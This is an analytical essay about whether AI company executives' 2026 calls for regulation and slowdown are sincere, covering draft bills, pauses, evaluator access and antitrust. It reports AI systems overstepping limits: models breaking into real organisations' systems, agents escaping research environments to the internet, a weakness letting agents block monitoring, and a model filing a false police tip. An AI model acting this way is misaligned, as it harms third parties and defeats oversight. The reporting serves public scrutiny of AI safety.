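The table compares two imaginary executives, one who cares only about his company's profits and one who cares only about the danger.

| Question | Cares only about profits | Cares only about the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Should small developers have to comply? | Yes, if they might become rivals | Only if they can build dangerous models |
| What happens when a law looks likely to pass? | He objects to the parts that would restrict his company | He supports it or asks for more |
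| May people sue a company that followed the rules? | No | Yes, if lawsuits make companies more careful |
| May states go further than federal law? | Only where that hurts rivals more | Yes, unless it makes the rules less effective |
| Does his view change with the political mood? | Often | Only when the evidence changes |

The table has no row for strict rules because both executives might want them. A law strict enough to stop a dangerous model would probably also stop some newcomers. Support for a strict law is therefore weak evidence about motive, unless the law would clearly hurt the speaker's company more than its rivals.

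Executives have mixed motives, and one who fears the dangers of AI may still oppose a bad bill. The most useful evidence comes from specific bills, where companies have to say which words they want to change.

### Altman's three positions

Altman worried about AI before he had an AI company to promote. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". A week later he called for governments to regulate it. He may have changed his mind since then, but he can't have invented the fear to sell ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022.

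When Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023, he said that he owned no shares in OpenAI and that new laws should not hold back smaller companies or open models. A month later, TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken the AI Act. In a September 2022 paper, the company had argued that GPT-3, its main model at the time, was not by itself a high-risk system. Altman might have answered that he wanted licences for much more powerful models. Even so, he was supporting rules that nobody had written yet after his company had opposed rules that were about to apply to it.

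When Sam Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz asked him how harmful it would be if America followed Europe and required developers to go through a heavy-handed prior approval process. Altman said it would be "disastrous". The question invited that answer, but two years earlier Altman had proposed an agency to license developers, which is a form of prior approval, and he did not defend that proposal at the hearing.

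The theory of regulatory capture explains this change only in part. A licence is most valuable to a leading company when its rivals need one too, and an American licence requirement could not have stopped the Chinese developer DeepSeek from releasing a strong, freely downloadable model in January 2025. But Altman's positions also followed the political mood. Senators wanted to hear about regulation in 2023 and about beating China in 2025. In September 2026, when the public was alarmed, he agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development.

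OpenAI's lobbying that month was openly opportunistic. The day after Jacob Coxon resigned, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, published an essay titled "The AI Policy Window Is Open. We Need to Act". According to Malone News, he called for mandatory national regulation, endorsed four California bills and ended with a section headed "Use the window". Curi reported that Alex Bores found OpenAI's proposals vague and thought the company really wanted to stop states from regulating. Bores was hardly neutral, since OpenAI's president had helped pay for the campaign against him.

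Malone News also finds it suspicious that The Wall Street Journal published its article about Coxon 18 minutes before he posted. The timing suggests he had spoken to the newspaper in advance, as people with a story often do, but it isn't evidence that a company arranged his resignation. OpenAI also had no obvious reason to help a man who was calling it irresponsible.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's record before October 2026 was more consistent. In 2024 it asked California to remove from SB 1047 the state's power to punish developers before any harm had occurred, and to rely more on liability afterwards. The change weakened the bill, but a company whose main aim was to avoid lawsuits would not have asked for it. In June 2025 Amodei opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws. CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reports that he wanted a federal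 law requiring developers to publish how they test their models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already did something similar, so the law would have required little extra work from them.

Amodei went further in June 2026. TRT Haber's *Anthropic Üst Yöneticisi Amodei'den yapay zeka için bağlayıcı düzenleme çağrısı* describes his proposal to regulate frontier models the way the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Models would have to pass technical tests, and the government could block or withdraw those that failed to meet high safety standards.

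On 16 October Politico reported that Anthropic had been privately showing members of Congress a draft bill. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) and Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington before it could act, and no other federal agency could suspend a model.

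The draft also had parts that would restrict Anthropic. Developers would have to write safety frameworks, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers and submit to periodic evaluation by independent organisations. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the department. In exchange, federal law would override some state laws on the same subjects.

Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objected that the government could do nothing about a model that might kill only a few people, and that Anthropic's draft bill ignored harms such as fraud. The first objection was a little unfair, because the threshold applied to blocking a model, not to the testing and reporting duties. Still, it was reasonable to ask why Anthropic had set the threshold so high, since none of the incidents disclosed that summer appeared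 to have come near it. Amodei feared that a group of agents might soon cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Under his company's draft, officials would have had to convince a judge that such damage was imminent before they could stop the model responsible.

Anthropic replied that the draft put into legal language the proposals it had been promoting since June. The figures of 50 people and $1 billion come from Californian law, but there they define the catastrophes that developers must plan for. In the draft they would limit the government's power to intervene, and a threshold that is sensible for planning can be much too high for intervention.

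Anthropic also had its own reason to want a judge involved. In June the US government had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Officials had made that decision in a series of hurried phone calls with its executives. A rule that only one department may act, and only through a court, would protect Anthropic from a repeat. The rule is also reasonable in principle, because it would protect any other company from an official with a grudge.

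Another weakness was that developers could pay their own evaluators, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator who wants the contract again next year may still hesitate to report problems. Karpf had raised a related problem in September, when Amodei proposed to give outside evaluators desks inside Anthropic. The company advertises jobs at around $400,000 a year, and an evaluator who does similar work for a fifth of that will eventually apply for one. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at its client Enron, and points out that bank supervisors are effective because the law places them inside the banks.

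Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, was kinder, calling the draft "pretty reasonable". He thought it went further than other frontier developers had gone but was weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The July version of the act would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk".

The plan to override state laws hurt Anthropic's reputation most, because the company had generally opposed the idea. The plan did not quite contradict its earlier position. In June it had written that states should keep their full authority "absent a strong federal law", which allows a strong federal law to replace state laws. But Anthropic was offering its own draft as that law, and the draft's high threshold made it hard to call strong. Curi reported that by 24 October Anthropic's head of public affairs had retreated from parts of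 the bill and people in Washington trusted the company less.

### The share offering

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere, but argues that he puts his commercial ambitions ahead of his concern because he was "not worried enough to delay going public". The offering took place on 19 November, almost ten weeks after the September essay. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that the offering raised a record $81.3 billion at $83 a share, valuing the company at around $1.5 trillion.

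At that valuation, a 1% rise in the share price would have been worth about $15 billion, far more than Anthropic could save through a favourable clause about audits. Advertising is therefore the more plausible selfish motive, if alarm does attract investors. Alarm might also put them off, since anyone thinking of buying shares could read in the September essay that the company wanted to slow down and wanted governments to limit what it could do.

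The offering doesn't prove that Amodei was insincere, either. If he is right that a careful company at the front makes the whole industry safer, that company needs money to stay there. The argument is convenient for Anthropic's shareholders, and Amodei can't test it, because nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without Anthropic.

Anthropic's shares now trade every day, so researchers can at least measure how investors react to its warnings. The shares were up about 8% early on 30 November, when Amodei published his second essay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). They had fallen below $83 the week before, so a large one-day movement was not unusual. A proper study would compare Anthropic's shares with those of similar companies after many warnings. If Anthropic's shares consistently rose, that would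 show that warnings benefit the company financially, though not that executives give them for that reason.

### What Amodei asked for in November

The November essay went much further than the October draft. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports Amodei's warning that nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) describes the legal proposals in more detail.

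| Subject | Draft bill, October | Essay, November |
|---|---|---|
| What the government could stop | A model's release or use | Release, and also training inside the company |
| When | Imminent risk of a catastrophe | When a model's capabilities outrun its safeguards |
| Who decides | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A qualified agency, through a defined process |
| State laws | Federal law overrides some of them | States may go further in most areas |
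| Outside evaluators | Periodic checks | Permanent access like an employee's |

Amodei also wrote that a company that follows the rules should still be open to lawsuits. This answers much of Khanna's complaint, although Khanna wanted criminal penalties as well. On liability and state law, Amodei is now close to the executive in the earlier table who cares only about the danger. We can't tell from the essay whether he changed the proposals because of the criticism or because Democrats had since won Congress and many of them had rejected a federal law that would override state laws.

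Parekh thinks the power to block training is "something close to a license to train", which is roughly what Altman proposed in 2023 and later dropped. Altman and Greg Brockman published their own essay a few hours after Amodei's. They wanted shared limits on how capable AI becomes, but in Parekh's account they gave governments no role in enforcing those limits.

People who suspect regulatory capture also fear licensing more than any other rule. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of an AI video start-up, who warned that the biggest companies would write the rules and "close the club behind them". He added that Amodei had spent pages on how to align AI and none on how to align the officials who would control it. This is a serious objection to any agency with so much power. The rules would probably not apply to Le Pogam's own company, but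 they would apply to a newcomer that wanted to train a frontier model.

The speed limit is harder to explain as an attack on rivals. Amodei wants Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new frontier model to help build its successors. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, and only for models that advance the frontier. The law's effect on competition would depend on which models it covered. If it covered only models that advance the frontier, it would mostly delay whoever was in the lead and give the others time to catch up. If every developer had to wait after every new model, the companies would tend to stay in their present order, which would suit Anthropic.

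Critics noticed that Anthropic wanted the law to require at least four times the delay it had imposed on itself. An executive in a race might sincerely want this, because a long wait hurts a company much less when its rivals have to wait too. But an executive might also call for strict rules without meaning it, since doing so carries almost no risk while the president is unlikely to sign them.

Amodei's plan drew opposite criticisms in December. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026) asked who would benefit most from his rules. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reported that safety experts thought the plan too weak to prevent the most dangerous advances, while Representative Greg Casar wanted a ban. A law could deserve both criticisms if, like the scrubber rule, it did little about the danger it addressed and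 a lot to discourage newcomers.

### Evidence that would separate the motives

Amodei probably believes his warnings. He was working on AI safety in 2016, years before he founded Anthropic, and even Karpf grants that he is sincere. He may also benefit from them, and people find it easy to believe that what helps their company helps everyone. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. In the best-known example, from 2022, the company had a working chatbot before OpenAI released ChatGPT but held it back. The delay turned out to be expensive, though nobody at the company could have known then how expensive.

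Private documents would reveal more than further essays. The public learned more about Anthropic's priorities from the October draft than from the June essay, because the draft contained numbers and named the people who could use each power. Seeing the changes that OpenAI and Anthropic request to the new Congress's bills would be just as useful, particularly if somebody published them next to the companies' public statements. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, but the total doesn't show whether its lobbyists were trying to strengthen or weaken bills.

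Internal forecasts would also be useful evidence. If executives told their boards that the danger was small while telling the public it was enormous, the warnings would look like advertising. Coxon alleged the reverse, that executives sound calmer in public than in private.

The companies' motives would also be easier to judge if a different company took the lead. The leading developer benefits when a law makes every developer wait, but its competitors benefit if only the leader is delayed. If Anthropic fell behind and kept asking for the same law, self-interest would be a much less convincing explanation.

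## What did the companies change after warning?

On 24 February 2026, seven months before Dario Amodei called for a slower pace, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The pledge had been in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes how it will handle dangerous capabilities, since 2023. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published safety plans and regular risk reports.

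Before Amodei published his September essay, Anthropic had withdrawn the one promise that might have required it to stop regardless of what its rivals did. The company had decided that stopping alone would achieve little. That position is consistent with the essay, in which he asked everyone to slow down together.

The table lists the main steps of 2026, with Jacob Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay included for comparison.

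| Date | Company | Step | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic | Drops its pledge to pause without adequate safeguards | Competition |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Announces a two-week pause in some training; largest run on hold until 28 August | Attack on Hugging Face; signs of dangerous hacking ability in a new model |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Reports a halt to outside cyber tests and a pause in riskier training | Break-ins by its models during tests |
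| *8 September* | | *Coxon resigns* | |
| *12 September* | Anthropic, OpenAI | *Amodei's essay*; both companies promise embedded evaluators | The essay |
| 20 September | OpenAI | Begins a pause in training its most capable models | A model reached the internet |
| 28 September (reported) | OpenAI | Shelves the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal test results |
| 1 October | OpenAI | Resumes training | Completion of security repairs |
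| 9 October | Anthropic | Discloses more incidents; restricts some internet access during training | A review of past behaviour |
| 15 October | Anthropic | Announces employee-like access for METR | Amodei's promise and the White House Accord |
| 16 November | OpenAI | Names four outside assessors | The accord, by its own account |

### The pauses and why they ended

OpenAI's first pause came three weeks before Coxon's post. It affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and developers reward success. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for concern, the attack on Hugging Face and preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's own safety framework. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported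 that the company was also moving resources to safety work.

Anthropic's halt was also a response to security failures. During misconfigured tests, its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) covers both the company's response and a new product for business customers, which monitors for misuse without retaining their data. The July employee letter may have influenced what both companies did in August, but what Coxon and Amodei wrote in September came too late to do so.

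The second OpenAI pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found unknown flaws in open-source software, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI said that none of the routes they found would have let agents escape easily while hiding from its monitors.

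One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much web software uses. Attackers could have used the flaw to run their own code on other people's systems. Brotli's developers had fixed the cause in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. OpenAI's search therefore had some value to people outside the company, regardless of OpenAI's view of Amodei's essay.

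*OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training without internet access on 1 October and announced this on 23 October. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research had disclosed several weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents prevent monitoring of hundreds of their actions. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked the patches.

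The September pause covered more of OpenAI's work than the August one but lasted 11 days instead of two weeks. OpenAI restarted once its own tests and fixes were done. If the warnings had made it much more willing to trade speed for safety, it might have stayed paused after the urgent repairs, perhaps until METR and Redwood had checked them.

The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of restraint. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Cancelling a release costs a company revenue and helps its competitors. However, a model that exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, especially for a company already under investigation, so a firm that cared only about profit might have made the same decision.

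Other releases continued. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after the essay, and by early November it had published a technical report on another model, Haiku 5.5. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, initially with restricted access. Amodei had not promised to stop releases, but customers comparing models in October would have noticed little slowdown.

### What Anthropic disclosed in October

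On Friday 9 October Anthropic published a report on earlier incidents in which its models had misused other organisations' systems. In *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, Ghaffary describes models exploiting basic software flaws to run commands, submitting forms they should not have, and getting around restrictions on public data. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic said it withheld the organisations' names at the request of some of them, and described the real-world impact as minimal.

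In the strangest case, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip on 18 July about an unsolved murder. It wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area", and left the name and contact fields empty. Its instructions prohibited creating accounts or submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. The harm was small, but a detective could have wasted days on the tip.

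Amodei had not mentioned these incidents at the White House lunch on 29 September, which annoyed officials. The White House said that Anthropic had discovered them in late September and contacted the government's new Super Intelligence Force on 9 October, a day later than Curi reports. By either date, Anthropic took roughly one to two weeks to report them, and it may have found them only days before the lunch or just after it. Anthropic told officials that it had finished its reviews before reporting them.

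The answer is reasonable, since an incomplete report can be wrong, but it doesn't address the Philadelphia police's complaint that the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip was "unacceptable". Most of that delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew about the incident. A company can't disclose behaviour it hasn't noticed, so the slow detection is probably more worrying than the slow disclosure.

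The incident prompted the administration to require AI companies to notify affected parties and deal with such incidents, even though the president had called the danger a hoax. Curi reports that companies found the process unclear and that Anthropic was working with the Super Intelligence Force on it.

### Development at Anthropic has sped up

METR researchers worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. They mainly studied how much AI was speeding up AI development, an acceleration Amodei gave as a reason to slow down. Their report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out on 5 November.

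Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's own index of benchmark results gave 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but was very unsure of that share. If the twofold and 80% estimates are both right, Anthropic would be improving its models only about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

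The index may exaggerate the change because it measures tasks that are easy to check and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. Staff told METR that they mainly used AI as an assistant and that it was not yet doing most research by itself. In informal polls, some employees thought the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, since people had put little effort into them and a speedup for one person is not the same as a speedup for the whole company.

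Amodei was therefore right about the trend he warned of, and his own company, Anthropic, was a good example of it. That is awkward for Anthropic but doesn't prove that it broke a promise. The acceleration began long before his essay, and METR finished its work less than seven weeks after he published it. He had also asked for a coordinated slowdown. Still, Anthropic had shown no sign of slowing down on its own.

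Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes his defence of the company's heavy redactions, which METR said removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would help other developers go faster. A public explanation of how to speed up AI research could indeed make the danger worse, but his argument also serves Anthropic's commercial interest in protecting valuable trade secrets.

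A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further in a comment included in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. After reading the assessment and Anthropic's policy, it looked to her as though the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" had been crossed.

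The February change could matter here. A dangerous capability without adequate safeguards would have been a reason to stop under the old pledge, but the new policy lets Anthropic continue as long as a competitor is close behind. McCandlish promised that the company would soon publish an analysis of where it stood.

### Who are the embedded evaluators?

The promise to embed outside evaluators is the change most clearly connected to the insiders' warnings, because Amodei proposed it in his essay and Altman adopted it the same day. There is also a good technical argument for it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing a finished model could not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the attack happened earlier in development. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and many risks depend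 on how a company monitors its systems as well as on the model.

In private, Anthropic and OpenAI offered evaluators less freedom than their chief executives had supported in public. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Yet as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over publication, according to people who spoke to Reuters for The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to rivals. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. By 8 October, Anthropic appeared to have softened its position in some of the talks.

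A week later Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun receiving employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers. Evaluators in the first, including SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. Those in the second see more and can publish without approval. METR is in the third, which has similar publication rights to the second and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

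On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares the terms for two of them with those for METR and SecureBio at Anthropic.

| Evaluator and company | Work | Limits on access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people assessing risks | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly |
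| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review of one chapter of a risk report | Narrow scope | Needs approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, looking for models that undermine their own safeguards | Staff outside a pre-approved list need OpenAI's involvement | Redactions; OpenAI must confirm claims that rest only on staff conversations |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six-week review of alignment tests, from early December | A handful of models; OpenAI decides on further requests | Redactions; no results about internal-only models |

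*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce's access is not comparable to the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, which is particularly limiting because the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face used an unreleased model. Transluce can give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the public won't see them.

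Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet, that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they could ask to speak to more staff.

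Employees also have to be willing to answer. According to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), another of the three, Mikita Balesni, wrote after the dismissals that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputed that it had fired people over their contact with evaluators. But even if the company had never punished anyone, a rule that conversations must go through it probably wouldn't reassure a nervous employee.

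Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the programme fell short of Altman's pledge. He also noticed that OpenAI's announcement did not mention the pledge and cited the White House Accord, which asks for less. Goodfire's work, which examines the internal workings of models mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, looked to him more like a contractor's job than an audit.

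Some of the terms are better than the criticism suggests. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says its team can publicly explain the limits on its work. Transluce is taking no payment and will report which requests OpenAI refused. If readers learn that OpenAI withheld something, they won't know what it was, but they will know to trust the conclusion less.

The most revealing reports so far came from work that predates the promise. McCandlish said the assessment of Anthropic's acceleration began well before the embedded programme and was separate from it. METR and Redwood's findings about OpenAI's security came from an earlier pilot, and SecureBio's published review concerned an earlier risk report. Apollo announced its pilot only in mid-November, and Transluce's was not due to start until early December. The September warnings probably gave evaluators more bargaining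 power, but companies were already giving some of them access.

### Can rivals legally agree to slow down?

Every pause in the first table was one company's own decision. Amodei's second step, limits that companies in democratic countries adopt together, had not visibly begun. KSAT reported in October that a coordinated slowdown faced several obstacles, even though the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI agreed that development needed to slow. The third step had made slightly more progress, because the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI incidents, but had not agreed to slow development.

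American antitrust law allows each company to slow down by itself for any reason, and rivals may jointly ask Congress for a law that restricts them all. Rivals can also usually share information about security flaws or develop common tests. A 1993 federal law partly protects some joint research and production ventures by requiring courts to weigh their benefits and by limiting damages if the partners register.

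An agreement to train smaller models or delay releases is much riskier under antitrust law because it looks like a promise not to compete, and good intentions are not a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court heard the case of a professional society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court ruled that a group could not defend a restraint on trade by arguing that competition itself was unsafe. In 1969 the government had also sued the big carmakers for allegedly agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled without admitting guilt. That case concerned slowing a technology that would have helped the public, but it shows that antitrust law can apply to agreements about the pace of innovation.

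The government could solve the antitrust problem by setting the limits itself, passing an exemption, or sponsoring a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The companies need politicians' help for all three, however sincerely they want a slowdown.

METR, which now has arrangements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, might help with part of the problem. It could in principle check whether each company is keeping to a limit without revealing one company's secrets to the other. But Reuters' sources said the measures under discussion included a ban on evaluators working inside two companies at once. Such a ban would protect trade secrets but make it harder to compare the companies.

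### Why might a company that wants a slowdown keep racing?

There are obstacles besides the law. Suppose two companies, A and B, each decide whether to slow down or race. The table gives invented scores for how much each company likes each result, based on both safety and profit.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A: 3, B: 3 | A: 0, B: 4 |
| **A races** | A: 4, B: 0 | A: 1, B: 1 |

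Companies A and B both prefer a joint slowdown, which gives them 3 each, to a race, which gives them 1 each. But if B slows down, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and nothing by slowing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does. B faces the same choice, so both race and end up with 1. An executive in this position can honestly ask for a joint slowdown while refusing to slow down first.

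Anthropic's February policy makes an exception for a company with a significant lead, which may lose less by slowing down alone. If company A would still get a payoff of 2 by slowing down while company B raced, A would do better to slow down than to race. Critics can fairly ask how large a lead Anthropic would need, because a competitor can erase a narrow lead with a single release.

The scores also help explain why companies paused after incidents without waiting for each other. Suppose that A's agents have just escaped, and that racing on without repairs would lower A's score by 2 because of lawsuits and lost customers. If B slows, A now gets 2 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets −1 by racing and 0 by slowing. A therefore slows down in either case. Once A has repaired its security, the penalty disappears and racing gives it the higher score again. OpenAI's two pauses fit this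 pattern, although the model is not evidence of what its executives were thinking.

Evaluators can make an agreement easier to keep. Suppose the scores are monthly, the agreement lasts a year, and each company resumes racing when it catches the other cheating. A company that keeps the agreement scores 3 × 12 = 36. One that cheats secretly for *k* months scores 4*k* + (12 − *k*), which exceeds 36 only if *k* is more than eight. METR needed about eleven weeks to assess Anthropic's acceleration, so on these numbers it would catch a cheating company in time.

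However, the calculation gives every month the same value. If AI systems are about to speed up their own development, a three-month lead might decide the race, and a company wouldn't care much about retaliation afterwards. An agreement is easiest to keep before that point, which is an argument for starting early.

### Executives who doubt that a slowdown is needed

In the model, both companies prefer a joint slowdown to a race, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta may not. On 15 September he implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and said that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to a report headlined *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. He argues that a careful company can delay a risky product by itself. This works well when the company would bear most of the damage and so has its own reason to wait, but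 badly for a catastrophe that would mostly hurt other people.

Nvidia, led by Jensen Huang, sells chips to most of the developers and does not compete with them at the frontier. In June 2025, Huang told reporters in Paris that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI, and argued that open development was the way to make it safe. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, expected him to keep opposing meaningful federal regulation, AP reported in December 2026. A slowdown could reduce demand for Nvidia's chips, so Huang's confidence aligns with his financial interest, though that doesn't make him wrong.

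Huang and Zuckerberg both signed the White House Accord, which committed them to safety controls but not to a slower pace. If Zuckerberg prefers a race to a joint slowdown, better evaluators and an antitrust exemption won't persuade Meta to slow down. Anthropic and OpenAI could slow down without Meta, but Meta would then catch up.
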